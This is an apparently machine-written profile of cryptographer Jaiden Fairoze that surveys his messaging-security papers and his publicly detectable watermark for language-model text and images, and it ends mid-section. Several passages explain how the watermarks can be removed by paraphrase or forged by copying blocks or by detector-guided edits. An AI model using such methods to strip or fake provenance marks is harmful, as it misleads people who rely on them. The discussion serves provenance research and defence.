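# Jaiden Fairoze: cryptographer of AI provenance and UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub fellow

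## Early research in secure messaging and the start of the Berkeley doctorate, 2020 to 2022

Jaiden Fairoze is a cryptographer who works on the provenance of AI-generated content, meaning where a text or image came from and the evidence for it. Their best-known result is a watermark for text from language models, a hidden signal that anyone can detect but nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* (Fairoze, 2026), their doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, describes it as the first scheme of its kind. The cryptographer Sanjam Garg was their advisor. In 2024–25 Fairoze was one of six graduate fellows at Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, a programme of research meant for policymakers, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*.

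Fairoze's first papers are about messaging apps, secret sharing and cryptocurrency, not AI. Their author lists also show Fairoze's path to Berkeley. *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues, 2020) lists Fairoze at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, with a student email address from the University of Melbourne. *hbACSS* (Yurek, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of February 2021, still gives the Melbourne address. Fairoze was at Berkeley by March 2022, when *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (Piet, Fairoze and Weaver, 2022) appeared, so the move happened between those two dates.

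### Hash functions, signatures and security proofs

A hash function turns any input, whether a word or a whole film, into a short fingerprint. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint or recover an unpredictable input from its fingerprint. Messaging apps use these functions to make new keys from old ones, so someone who has today's key can compute tomorrow's but not yesterday's.

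A digital signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a secret key and a matching public key. Signing uses the secret key to produce a signature on a message. Verification uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message. In practice, the signer usually signs a hash of the message, which is safe only because nobody can find a second message with the same hash, for which the signature would also be valid. The scheme is unforgeable if an attacker who has the public key and can request signatures on any messages they like still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message.

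A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with a single key that both sides share, so anyone who can check a MAC could also have made it. That is fine between two people in a chat, and Fairoze's messaging work uses MACs. It would not work for the later watermark, because the public has to be able to run the detector.

To prove a scheme secure, cryptographers describe the attack as a game. A challenger runs the scheme, and an adversary gets a fixed list of powers and a condition for winning. In a forgery game, the adversary's "advantage" is the probability of winning. In a guessing game, the challenger picks a secret bit, for example to decide which of two messages to encrypt, and the adversary has to guess the bit. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the advantage is $2\cdot|\Pr[\text{win}]-1/2|$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an adversary who is always right. The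 proof then shows that any efficient adversary with more than a negligible advantage could be used to efficiently solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

Such a proof can be correct and still leave users exposed, because the game may omit something that real attackers can do. Both of Fairoze's messaging papers are about omissions of this sort. Fairoze used the same method again in the dissertation. Its part on context leakage, meaning what a model's outputs reveal about private data in its prompt or memory, is built around a game Fairoze defined, in which an adversary tries to recover a secret.

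### What a cloned phone can do

The Double Ratchet, the algorithm at the core of Signal, WhatsApp and several other messengers, gives every message its own key. Two people, Alex and Blake, start from a shared secret called the root key. Each also has a private number and a public value computed from it, which they use in a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. If Alex's private number is $x$ and Blake's is $y$, Alex sends $g^x$ and Blake sends $g^y$. Alex then computes $(g^y)^x$ and Blake computes $(g^x)^y$. Both get $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper who has seen only the public values cannot feasibly compute.

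Whenever the conversation changes direction, the new sender draws a fresh private number and mixes the new shared value into the root key:

$$(\text{new root key},\ \text{chain key}) = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{old root key},\ g^{xy})$$

KDF stands for key-derivation function, in practice a hash function. For as long as the same person keeps sending, a simpler ratchet runs on the chain key alone:

$$(\text{next chain key},\ \text{message key}) = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{chain key})$$

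The phone deletes keys after use, and nobody can feasibly run the KDF backwards, so a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. This is called forward secrecy. The thief can still run the chain forwards, and only fresh private numbers stop this. Once Alex and Blake have each replied to the other, the thief lacks an input to the root key and can no longer read new messages. Cryptographers call this recovery post-compromise security.

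Suppose an attacker, Evan, copies the entire state of Blake's phone, including the identity keys. For a while, Evan can read what Alex sends to Blake and can write to Alex as Blake. Post-compromise security means that Evan loses this ability after Alex and the real Blake have exchanged a round of messages. Cremers and colleagues tested ten apps for this property, using emulated Android phones and, for two of the apps, Windows virtual machines. Alex and Blake first sent each other five messages each. The researchers then cloned Blake's device and kept the clone offline while Alex and the original Blake exchanged five more messages each, which is more than enough to restore security. Finally, they took the original offline, switched on the clone, and used it to communicate with Alex.

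| App | Messages from the healing period that the clone obtained | What happened when the clone took over |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | None | Messages failed; only the receiver saw an error |
| WhatsApp | None | Chat continued, no warning |
| Facebook Secret Conversations | All five from Alex | Chat continued, no warning |
| Skype Private Conversations | The first from Alex | Chat ended, with an error on both devices |
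| Viber | None | Chat continued, no warning |
| Wire | The first two from Alex | Messages failed; the receiver saw an error |
| Wickr | All five from Alex | Chat continued, no warning |
| Olvid | None | Clone's messages failed, but Alex's still reached it |
| Threema | None | Chat continued, no warning |
| Telegram X | All ten | Chat continued, no warning |

Evan is a weak attacker by the field's standards, with no control of the network and no tools beyond the app's own screen, so the failures are more informative than the passes. Threema kept the healing-period messages from the clone even though it had no ratchet for post-compromise security, so a pass in the middle column is weak evidence that an app's cryptography protected the messages. The results in the right-hand column are worse. Six apps let an impostor continue as Blake, and only two of those, Threema and Telegram X, had made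 no attempt at post-compromise security.

Cremers and colleagues conjecture that developers of apps built on the Double Ratchet allowed this behavior to help people who lose their phones, and conversations with the makers of one popular app supported this. A user who reinstalls a messenger has lost every key, and the app has to let them start again. A phone can also send a message and then fail to save its updated keys. But if Alex's app accepts a fresh start from Blake, it will also accept one from Evan, who only has to pretend to have lost everything. Cremers and colleagues prove that no protocol can tolerate that kind of loss and also provide full post-compromise security, and they then pursue the weaker goal of detecting the clone.

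The detector adds a counter and a MAC to each message. The MAC is made with an "epoch key", which is the hash of the root key that the session started with. When a message arrives, Alex's phone verifies the MAC and checks that the counter is no lower than the last one it accepted. If either check fails, someone has cloned Blake's device. Suppose Evan copies the phone when Blake's counter is at 10, and Blake goes on to 15. If Evan resumes from the copied state and sends message 11, the counter is too low. If Evan instead claims to have lost everything and starts a new session, the counters return to zero and Alex notices nothing until the real Blake sends a message with a MAC from the old epoch key. The check allows a repeated counter because a phone that hasn't been cloned will send the same number twice if it fails to save its state. The counter and MAC add 36 bytes to each message.

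The team used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to prove that the detector on an honest user's phone reports a clone only when one exists. Their model uses 21 rules and 20 lemmas, and assumes that messages arrive in order and that the attacker uses the app only as an ordinary user would. The detector can't be guaranteed to find every clone, because a clone may do nothing to distinguish itself from the original. When it does report one, the user doesn't learn which of the two is the original.

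### What earlier proofs of the Double Ratchet left out

At Berkeley, Fairoze went back to the same algorithm with Garg and three others. Two groups had already published formal analyses of it. In 2017, Cohn-Gordon and co-authors had covered the exchange of keys but not the encrypted messages. In 2019, Alwen, Coretti and Dodis had covered messages, but their security definition restricted what the adversary could do right after a break-in. Bienstock, Fairoze and colleagues set out to write a definition with fewer gaps in *A More Complete Analysis of the Signal Double Ratchet Algorithm*, presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2022.

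They used a framework called universal composability. The definition replaces the separate game for each property with an imaginary service that delivers messages perfectly and gives an attacker only what the definition lists. A protocol meets the definition if no efficient observer can distinguish the protocol from this service. The guarantee still holds when other protocols run on top of the first, which separate games do not ensure.

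To show that the older definitions were too weak, the paper presents six deliberately flawed versions of the Double Ratchet. Each fails the new definition but passes at least one of the old ones. In one version, a phone that draws a string of random bits that are all zeros sends everything afterwards without encryption. The 2017 model did not rule this out because it let the adversary see random bits but not choose them, so the chance of drawing all zeros was negligible. Another version includes the sender's new public value only in the first message of a turn, so the recipient cannot read the second message if it arrives first.

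The authors concede that some of these look contrived, and the all-zeros one certainly does. Two others are harder to dismiss. In one, a phone keeps an old sending key for too long, so a thief can insert a forged message into a turn the owner had already finished. The 2019 paper itself described this version of the algorithm. In the other, the phone generates its next private number before it needs it, which gives a thief an extra chance to steal it. Signal's own white paper presents this as the main version and suggests waiting only later in the document.

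The main theorem is that Signal's Double Ratchet, in the strongest form its white paper describes, meets the new definition. The proof treats the KDF and the cipher as idealised random objects and relies on a stronger form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption than the 2019 proof did. The definition requires that recipients can decrypt messages in whatever order they arrive. The clone detector of 2020 would not meet this requirement, because it has to hold a message back until the earlier ones have arrived.

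Bienstock and colleagues also found a weakness. When Alex starts a turn with a fresh private number $x$, the phone has to keep $x$ until Blake replies, because it needs $x$ to read the reply. Suppose a thief copies the root key just before the turn, then breaks in again and copies $x$ after Alex has sent some messages but before Blake replies. Blake's last public value is not secret, so the thief can compute the shared value, then the chain key, and then every message key of that turn. This exposes even the messages Alex sent between the two break-ins, which should have been safe because Alex had mixed in fresh randomness after the first theft and deleted the message keys before the second. Bienstock and colleagues call the weakness minor. It requires two thefts within one turn and exposes only that turn.

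In the repair, the phone computes the shared value $I$ for the turn, then stores $x' = x\cdot H(I)$ in place of $x$, where $H$ is a hash function. Blake also knows $I$ and can work out the matching public value, $(g^{x})^{H(I)}$, so the conversation continues as before. A thief who finds $x'$ cannot recover $I$. The change does not lengthen messages and adds a little computation once per turn. The authors named the result the Triple Ratchet. Signal has been investigating a different protocol with the same name as a defence against quantum computers, which Auerbach, Dodis and colleagues (2025) mention in *How to Compare Two-Party Secure Messaging Protocols*.

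### Ethereum miners and faulty dealers

Unlike the other papers, the Ethereum study relies on measurement rather than proof. In 2022 miners still chose which transactions went into each block of Ethereum's ledger, and in what order, and they could profit from that power. A miner who saw a large purchase coming could buy first, then sell immediately afterward at the price the purchase had pushed up. Piet and colleagues ran a modified Ethereum node for twelve days in February 2022 and logged every transaction that users announced publicly. Any transaction that appeared in a block without having been announced must have reached the miner privately. They then represented each block as a graph of transfers between wallets and searched it for loops that start and end in the same currency and pass through at least one other.

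The search found more than $6 million in such profits, two thirds of which went directly to miners. Traders collected 87.6% of the total through private transactions, and the total made up 9.2% of miners' profit from transaction fees. Four blocks held so much that a miner with over a tenth of the network's computing power could have gained by rewriting recent blockchain history to take the money. The search covered only twelve days, and the program skipped transactions it could not decode, so the total is more likely too low than too high. Fairoze's later work with Peitong Duan, a 2024 paper on packet lengths in real-time communication, also studied what an outsider can learn from traffic. The paper is listed on his page in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Jaiden Fairoze*.

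The secret-sharing paper, by Yurek and colleagues, appeared at the NDSS conference in 2022. In secret sharing, a dealer splits a secret among $N$ servers so that any $t+1$ of them can rebuild it and any $t$ learn nothing. Here up to $t$ servers, just under a third, may be faulty, and so may the dealer. On a network with unpredictable delays, a crashed server also looks just like a slow one. Earlier protocols that guaranteed every honest server its share became impractical as servers were added, because their overhead grew at least as the square of the number of servers. The new design's overhead grows roughly in line with that number. One benchmark measured how fast it produced the random masks that let clients submit private inputs to a joint computation. It produced about 39 masks per second of processor time with 31 servers and about 9 with 127.

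The saving comes from how the protocol handles a cheating dealer. The dealer encrypts all the shares and spreads the encrypted data across the servers so that every honest server is sure to receive something. A server whose share turns out to be invalid can use that data as evidence against the dealer, which the other servers can check for themselves. After that, the dealer's secret no longer needs protection, so the servers can recover their shares efficiently in the open. A year later, Fairoze would also want watermarks to provide evidence that a stranger could check.

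## A publicly detectable watermark for AI-generated text, 2023 to 2024

Fairoze's first paper on AI, *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, came out as a preprint on 26 October 2023. It showed how to hide a digital signature in the wording of a language model's output, so that anyone with the provider's public key could check for it. Fairoze wrote it with Garg, Somesh Jha, Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and Mingyuan Wang. In May 2024 they posted a revision that could handle predictable text, and in December *IACR Communications in Cryptology* accepted the final version.

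### Watermarks with a secret key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A watermark alters this draw. In a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and co-authors published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of tokens, and the software raises their probability. People who don't know the list use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, but watermarked text contains more, so anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting them. Other designs use the key to replace the randomness of the draw and leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. One of these, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, comes with a proof that nobody without the key can feasibly tell watermarked text from ordinary text.

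All of these schemes use the same key to embed the watermark and to detect it, so the provider has to run the detector. Fairoze and colleagues object to this on two grounds. Someone who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical record would have to send the summary to the provider. And if a court wanted to know whether a provider's model had produced some harmful text, the accused company would run the test itself. Publishing the key would remove both problems, but it would also let anyone watermark text they had written themselves.

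Liu and co-authors had already worked on the same problem in 2023, training one neural network to embed a signal and another to detect it, but they had no proof that the signal was hard to forge. The October preprint therefore claims the first *provable* scheme with public detection.

### How to hide a signature in text

A digital signature suits a publicly detectable watermark because making one requires the secret key, but checking it requires only the public key. A signature attached separately would be lost as soon as someone copied and pasted the text, so it has to be embedded in the choice of words.

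The provider first generates a pair of signing keys and a random string $r$, and publishes $r$ along with the public key. Every hash in the scheme takes $r$ as an extra input, which the formulas here leave out. To watermark a text, the software then does the following:

1. It lets the model write a first block $t$ of $\ell$ tokens in the ordinary way.
2. It computes two different hashes of that block, $h_1 = H_1(t)$ and $h_2 = H_2(t)$.
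3. It signs $h_1$, adds spare bits for repairing errors, and masks the result with $h_2$:

$$c = h_2 \oplus \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Sign}(h_1))$$

4. For each bit of $c$ in turn, it has the model draft another block of $\ell$ tokens and hashes the draft down to a single bit with a third function, $H_3$. If the hash equals the bit, the block stays. Otherwise the software discards it and asks for a new draft.

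XOR ($\oplus$) flips the bits of the encoded signature wherever $h_2$ has a 1. This mask is necessary because the spare bits depend on the others, and a pattern in the bits could show up as a pattern in the text. To anyone without $r$, the masked codeword $c$ looks random. (The caption of the paper's main diagram swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$ in its wording, but its formula and the algorithm both sign $h_1$.)

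In a toy example, the signature is the single bit 1, which the code repeats four times to give 1111. If $h_2$ is 0100, then $c$ is 1011. With blocks of five tokens, the model writes five ordinary tokens and then four more blocks, whose hashes must be 1, 0, 1 and 1. Each draft of a block has the right hash about half the time, so a block takes two tries on average and the whole codeword takes about eight tries. The codeword occupies 20 tokens, the block length times the codeword length, but the model drafts about 40 tokens to produce it.

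Anyone can detect the watermark without the model. They hash the four later blocks to get 1011, hash the first block to get 0100, and XOR the two to recover 1111. They decode this to the signature, 1, and verify it against $h_1$ with the public key. If they don't know where the watermark begins, they try every starting position.

The software can also put several bits into each block. Using $\beta$ bits per block shortens the text by a factor of $\beta$ but requires an average of $2^\beta$ drafts per block. Since the method only needs drafts, an outside company could watermark the output of a model it reaches through an API, though Fairoze and colleagues expected the cost to rule this out for many uses.

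### Predictable text and error correction

Sometimes the model has almost no choice of next word. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word will be "Rex". If a whole block is this predictable, every draft is identical and so has the same hash. If that hash is wrong, the software could go on drafting forever.

The 2023 preprint mentioned error correction only as future work. In the final version, the software stops after a set number of tries and keeps the closest match, which leaves a wrong bit in the codeword. If this happens in the third of the four later blocks in the toy example, the detector recovers 1001 instead of 1011, and removing the mask gives 1101. Three of the four bits are 1, so the decoder outputs 1111 and the signature is intact. Without the error-correcting code, the wrong bit would have made the signature invalid.

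Practical codes work on the same principle as repetition but add fewer bits. If any two codewords differ in at least $d$ places, the decoder can repair up to $(d-1)/2$ errors, because the damaged string is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. In the experiments, the code lengthened the signature from 328 to 360 bits and could repair two errors.

The proofs need a measure of how much choice the model has. They use min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest outcome of a distribution $D$:

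$$H_\infty(D) = -\log_2 \max_x \Pr[D = x]$$

Fairoze and colleagues assume that every block of $\ell$ tokens has a min-entropy of at least $\alpha$ bits, which means no block has a probability above $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 10, the most likely next block has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing. Error correction allows a few exceptions.

### The four guarantees

The paper defines security through four properties. Here $\lambda_c$ is the number of bits in the codeword, with one bit per block.

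| Property | Definition | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The detector has only a negligible chance of missing an honestly watermarked text of at least $\delta_c$ tokens | $\delta_c = \ell + \ell\lambda_c$, the length of one full watermark |
| Soundness | An attacker who has the public key and many watermarked texts has only a negligible chance of making a text that passes, unless it shares $\delta_s$ consecutive tokens with one of them | $\delta_s = \ell$, one block |
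| Robustness | The watermark survives any edit that leaves $\delta_r$ consecutive tokens intact | $\delta_r = 2(\ell + \ell\lambda_c)$, two full watermarks |
| Distortion-freeness | No efficient test without the public key can tell watermarked from ordinary output with an advantage above $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ grows |

Distortion-freeness may seem surprising for a method that throws away half of what the model writes. The hash function $H_3$ sorts all possible next blocks into those that hash to 0 and those that hash to 1. If each group had a total probability of exactly one half, then picking a random bit and drawing a block from the matching group would be the same as drawing a block directly. The proof shows that the split is almost always close to even:

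$$\Pr_{H_3}\left[\,\left|\Pr_D[H_3(D)=1]-\tfrac12\right| \ge \tfrac12\sqrt{\alpha}\,2^{-\alpha/2}\right] \le 2\cdot 2^{-\alpha}$$

With 20 bits of min-entropy, at most about two hash functions in a million would deviate from an even split by more than 0.0022. Since the bits of the masked codeword also look random, the watermarked text is nearly indistinguishable from ordinary text.

Robustness holds because a long text carries several watermarks end to end, and any passage twice as long as one watermark must contain a complete one. Soundness follows from the security of the signature scheme. A text that passes detection contains a valid signature on the hash of its first block, so an attacker who didn't copy that block from a genuine text must have forged the signature.

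This guarantee is weaker than the word "unforgeable" suggests, because the signature covers only the first block. An attacker can copy that block, read the codeword off the rest of the genuine text, and have any language model write a new continuation with the same hashes. The result passes detection, and under the paper's definition it isn't a forgery, because one block matches. Fairoze and colleagues describe a version of this attack. Their defence is to make each hash also depend on all the earlier blocks of the watermark, so that swapping a block in the middle disturbs the later ones. The attacker can still write a new continuation from left to right, with about as much work as the provider did. A longer first block would force the attacker to copy more, but the attacker could still replace the rest. Fairoze and colleagues also write that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine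 tokens, but this does not follow from their theorem when blocks are short.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) proposed a stricter definition of unforgeability in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. They count a text as forged if it passes detection but is far from everything the model wrote. In their construction, each long block of text carries a signature on the block before it, so only the last block of a passage is unsigned. Their public-key version uses the Fairoze scheme to embed the signatures. The signatures tolerate a limited number of substitutions, and the detector can recover the original wording, but the guarantee does not cover insertions or deletions.

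### Experiments by the authors and by others

For the 2023 preprint, Fairoze and colleagues embedded a 768-bit signature in text from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Every ten tokens carried four bits, and one watermark took 1,930 tokens. They measured an average entropy of about 3.8 bits per token, but many tokens had almost none, so the scheme hashes blocks of tokens rather than single tokens.

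The final version shortened the signature to 328 bits and used Mistral 7B for most of the quality tests. The program now measured blocks in characters, because tokenizers do not always split the same string the same way. At two bits per block, a watermark took about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks.

To test quality, Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score 250 completions per setting on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages fell between 27 and 40 for every method, including text with no watermark, which they took as evidence that the scheme is distortion-free. But the scores varied so widely within each method that the test could have missed a sizeable loss of quality.

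Generating watermarked text was slower than generating text without a watermark, but about twice as fast as with the secret-key scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Error correction made the running time much steadier on five of the ten prompts, where some runs had stalled on predictable passages. Detection took about a hundredth of a second, against 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme, although the program was given the signature's starting position. Fairoze and coauthors did not report a detection rate because they considered detection to follow from the proofs.

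In an outside test reported in *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the scheme on small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They detected the watermark in 97.4% of 1,000-token texts, but the effect on the text was severe.

| Measure | No watermark | Fairoze scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower means more natural text) | 5.10 | 1,885 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 81.1% | 1.4% |
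| Programming tasks solved (HumanEval) | 54.9% | 0% |
| Time per token | 25 ms | 181 ms |

The poor maths and coding scores don't refute the proof. A correct answer leaves the model little choice of words, so these tasks violate the min-entropy assumption. The perplexity figure is harder to explain this way, because it comes from open-ended prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts a text. Fairoze and colleagues had avoided it because it can reward repetition, but that can't account for a gap this large. A likely cause is that short blocks often have too little entropy, so the software keeps rejecting sensible drafts until an odd one happens to match. The test conditions may also have contributed, since another scheme designed to be distortion-free, by Kuditipudi and co-authors, also scored below 4% on the maths and coding tasks.

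### Edits, paraphrase and the impossibility result

A reader can detect the watermark only if one complete copy survives, which means an unbroken stretch of about 1,000 tokens in the most compact setting. Shorter texts can't carry a watermark. Inserting one character shifts every later block. Replacing one word changes the hash of its block and all later hashes, because each hash depends on the earlier blocks. A code that repairs two errors can't correct all these changes, and paraphrasing the text removes the watermark.

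The same dependence causes trouble even when no one edits the text. After the software keeps a block with the wrong hash, the published pseudocode feeds the intended bit into the next hash, while the detector feeds in the bit it recovered. If the pseudocode is followed literally, one such block would scramble every bit after it. The generator would have to carry the wrong bit forward for error correction to work as described.

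Fragility also undermines one use Fairoze and colleagues had in mind, letting a provider disown text that lacks its watermark, because a missing watermark is poor evidence if a single edit can remove it.

Fairoze and co-authors acknowledge that the watermark is easy to remove, and say they aimed only for "weak robustness". They justify this by citing a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhang and co-authors that strong robustness, meaning a watermark that survives any rewriting that preserves quality, is impossible in general. The attack behind that proof makes many small random changes to a text and keeps those that do not make it worse. If the attacker can judge quality and keep finding new variants, the text eventually changes so much that the watermark is gone. Zhang and co-authors also used this attack to remove several secret-key watermarks.

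This is a good reason not to promise that a watermark will survive every paraphrase, but it doesn't explain why one has to break when someone changes a word. Fairoze and colleagues point to a public scheme by Golowich and Moitra, also from 2024, that tolerates a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and they suggest making it more efficient as future work. They also propose protecting the first block and the signature with a stronger code, which might let a watermark survive the replacement of 10% of the words. That would only work if the hashes stopped depending on earlier blocks, which would remove the defence against swapped blocks.

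### Public detection without signatures

Three years after the preprint, providers were still using secret keys. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) list watermarks from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as in production, and note that most providers keep their detectors private. They judge the Fairoze scheme "weakly robust" because a contiguous span of text must survive, and conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

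They then measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. In texts of about 360 tokens with secret-key watermarks, paraphrasing without a detector removed the watermark in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the scheme. A detector that showed a score for every token raised this to almost 100%. Forgery almost never worked without a detector, but it succeeded up to 79% of the time with token scores. When the detector gave only a yes-or-no result, forgery succeeded about 1% of the time or less.

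Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The software picks one of the keys at random for each token, and the provider publishes a detector for only one of them. An attacker who uses this detector to forge a watermark raises the public score $S_\text{pub}$ but cannot control the private score $S_\text{priv}$. The difference $S_\text{pub} - S_\text{priv}$ should be close to zero on untouched text, so the provider can treat a large gap as a sign of tampering. This tampering test caught most straightforward forgeries, but it was less effective against attackers who knew about it and stopped before the gap grew too large. When these attackers used token scores to guide their word edits, up to 45% of their forgeries passed both the watermark test and the tampering test. The public can't run the tampering test because it requires the private key. Milis and colleagues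 suggest that providers could license the full detector to trusted partners such as regulators and investigators.

Luan and colleagues keep the whole key secret and change how people query the detector. The user sends the provider disguised pieces of the text, and the provider returns a keyed value for each, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to. The user then removes the disguise and counts the green tokens. The provider never sees the text and can't pass off a false result, which addresses both of Fairoze's original objections. The method detected 99.4% of watermarked texts that were only 200 tokens long. But the provider's replies reveal which tokens are green, so someone with enough queries can assemble a text that passes as watermarked. The provider can also refuse to respond, whereas anyone can check a signature in the text without the provider's help.

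## The AI Policy Hub fellowship and the limits of image watermarks, 2024 to 2025

Fairoze spent the academic year 2024–25 as a fellow of Berkeley's AI Policy Hub while continuing to work on watermarks. He published two papers that year that went beyond text. One is a survey of the field with 13 co-authors. The other, which he wrote during an internship at Google DeepMind, is about whether an image watermark can be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once. It describes how to build such a watermark but shows that one of the required components doesn't exist yet.

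### The fellowship

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and CITRIS, a University of California technology research centre, launched the Hub in March 2022, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, helped fund it. The institute's grant page, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), lists a recommended amount of $600,000. The fellows came from different disciplines and received mentoring, training sessions and introductions to policymakers. In all, the Hub had 11 faculty advisors and 18 fellows in three cohorts, according to CITRIS's March 2026 retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*.

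The other five fellows of 2024–25 worked on different problems. Syomantak Chaudhuri studied privacy methods that let users set their own level of protection, and Mengyu Han studied how to collect reports of AI incidents. Audrey Mitchell worked on AI in legal proceedings, Ezinne Nwankwo on data-driven tools in social services, and Laura Pathak on how to involve stakeholders in developing AI.

All six presented their research at a symposium in Berkeley on 22 April 2025. Fairoze spoke about cryptographic methods for verifying the provenance of AI systems, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance*. CITRIS's announcement, *2025 UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium*, lists his topic as "cryptography for AI auditing". Neither description includes a recommendation, so they don't show what Fairoze thinks of any particular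 law. The survey does address policymakers, but it represents the views of all 14 authors.

### The survey's definitions and its advice to policymakers

*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 100 papers on watermarks for text, images, audio and video. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for this kind of survey. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

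Zhao and colleagues prefer watermarks to classifiers that look for accidental traces of AI. Such classifiers typically make at least one error per thousand cases, and they get worse as models improve. A watermark can come with a guarantee against false alarms, which the survey defines as follows:

$$\Pr_{\text{key}}[\mathrm{Detect}(x)=\text{true}] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every fixed } x$$

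The probability is over the random choice of key. Before the provider picks a key, the detector has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of flagging any given text, regardless of its style or author.

The survey also distinguishes two guarantees about quality. A distortion-free watermark leaves any single output looking ordinary, while an "undetectable" one does so for any number of outputs together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a watermark that makes an image model draw only excellent dogs. Each picture would pass inspection on its own, and the problem would become visible only across several pictures.

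Robustness and unforgeability are harder to reconcile. Suppose a model writes a harmless recipe and someone swaps one ingredient for a poison. A robust detector should still find the watermark because the text has barely changed, so the attacker can blame the provider for the poisoned version. Zhao and colleagues propose two tests for the same watermark. The first tolerates edits and shows that AI was involved. The second, attribution, accepts only the model's exact output and can support an accusation against the provider. With digital signatures, the provider can publish the attribution key without making forgery possible. Fairoze's text watermark, as published, does not meet this strict definition because it accepts a text that shares only part of a genuine output, but according to the survey it could easily be extended to do so.

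They left open whether a scheme can efficiently combine public attribution with strong robustness, and whether stronger kinds of robustness are possible in theory. The text scheme by Lin and colleagues, which tolerates some substituted words, is a partial answer. Its users can trade robustness against unforgeability by chaining signatures over longer passages.

The survey also warns about abuse by providers. With many schemes, a dishonest company could take a picture a person drew, construct a key that makes it appear watermarked, and claim to have generated it. Publicly committing to the key in advance would prevent this in some of these schemes. A provider could also hide a user's ID in every image, letting anyone with the detector identify the person behind an anonymous account.

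Zhao and colleagues describe mandates as an important step but find the legal texts vague. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to offer a public tool that detects their images, video and audio. The watermark behind such a tool need not be publicly detectable in Fairoze's sense, since a provider could presumably keep the key and answer queries. The EU AI Act requires machine-readable marking and names both watermarks and cryptographic methods as options. Zhao and colleagues want lawmakers to match the rules to what current schemes can do and to recognise that the schemes differ. They add that detecting AI content from every provider would take a common standard, perhaps backed by legislation and international agreements. Open models add another difficulty because their users can change how the software generates text and leave out the watermark. Eddan Katz, head of policy at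 the company Encypher, wrote in AI Frontiers that by August 2026 new EU and California laws required AI companies to sign their media outputs, with camera makers to follow.

### Signed metadata, watermarks and retrieval

Images can hold much more hidden data than text, so they are a more promising medium for a watermark that is both robust and publicly detectable. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing the existing ways to establish where an image came from. Three of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which makes the SynthID watermark, and the fourth was Somesh Jha, who had also worked on the text scheme. They presented the paper at the AISTATS conference in May 2025.

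| Method | Unforgeable | Robust | Publicly detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Industry watermarks | No | Yes | No |
| Retrieval from a database | No | Yes | No; someone has to run the database |

C2PA is a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. The creator's software attaches a signed record, called a manifest, that describes how the image was made and edited. The manifest contains a cryptographic hash of the image, so if even a single bit of the image changes, the manifest no longer matches it. Anyone can check the signature, but they can also delete the manifest, and many websites remove it by accident.

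A watermark stays in the pixels and needs no new web infrastructure, but providers keep their detectors private. Retrieval stores a compact description of every generated image and searches the collection for a match. It tolerates edits, but competing companies would have to share a database, which could become too large to manage.

### A signature in the last bit of each colour

The paper's first scheme puts a signature into the pixels with no metadata at all. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. The hash halves every value $v$ and rounds down, and the provider signs the result. The software then writes one signature bit $b$ into each value:

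$$\mathrm{Hash}(v)=\lfloor v/2\rfloor, \qquad v' = 2\lfloor v/2\rfloor + b$$

A colour value of 201, for example, has a hash of 100, which is half the value rounded down. The value becomes 200 to carry a 0 and stays at 201 to carry a 1. Both numbers have the same hash, so hiding the signature does not change what was signed. The detector reads the signature from the last bits, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature against it. No value changes by more than 1, which nobody can see.

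An attacker gains nothing by copying the signature bits into another picture, because the other picture has a different hash. Two images have the same hash only if none of their colour values differ by more than 1, in which case they look identical. But the scheme is as fragile as C2PA's hash. Brightening the picture by one step changes 201 to 202 and the hash to 101, which makes the signature invalid. Saving the picture as a JPEG would do similar damage throughout the image.

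### Signing what the picture looks like

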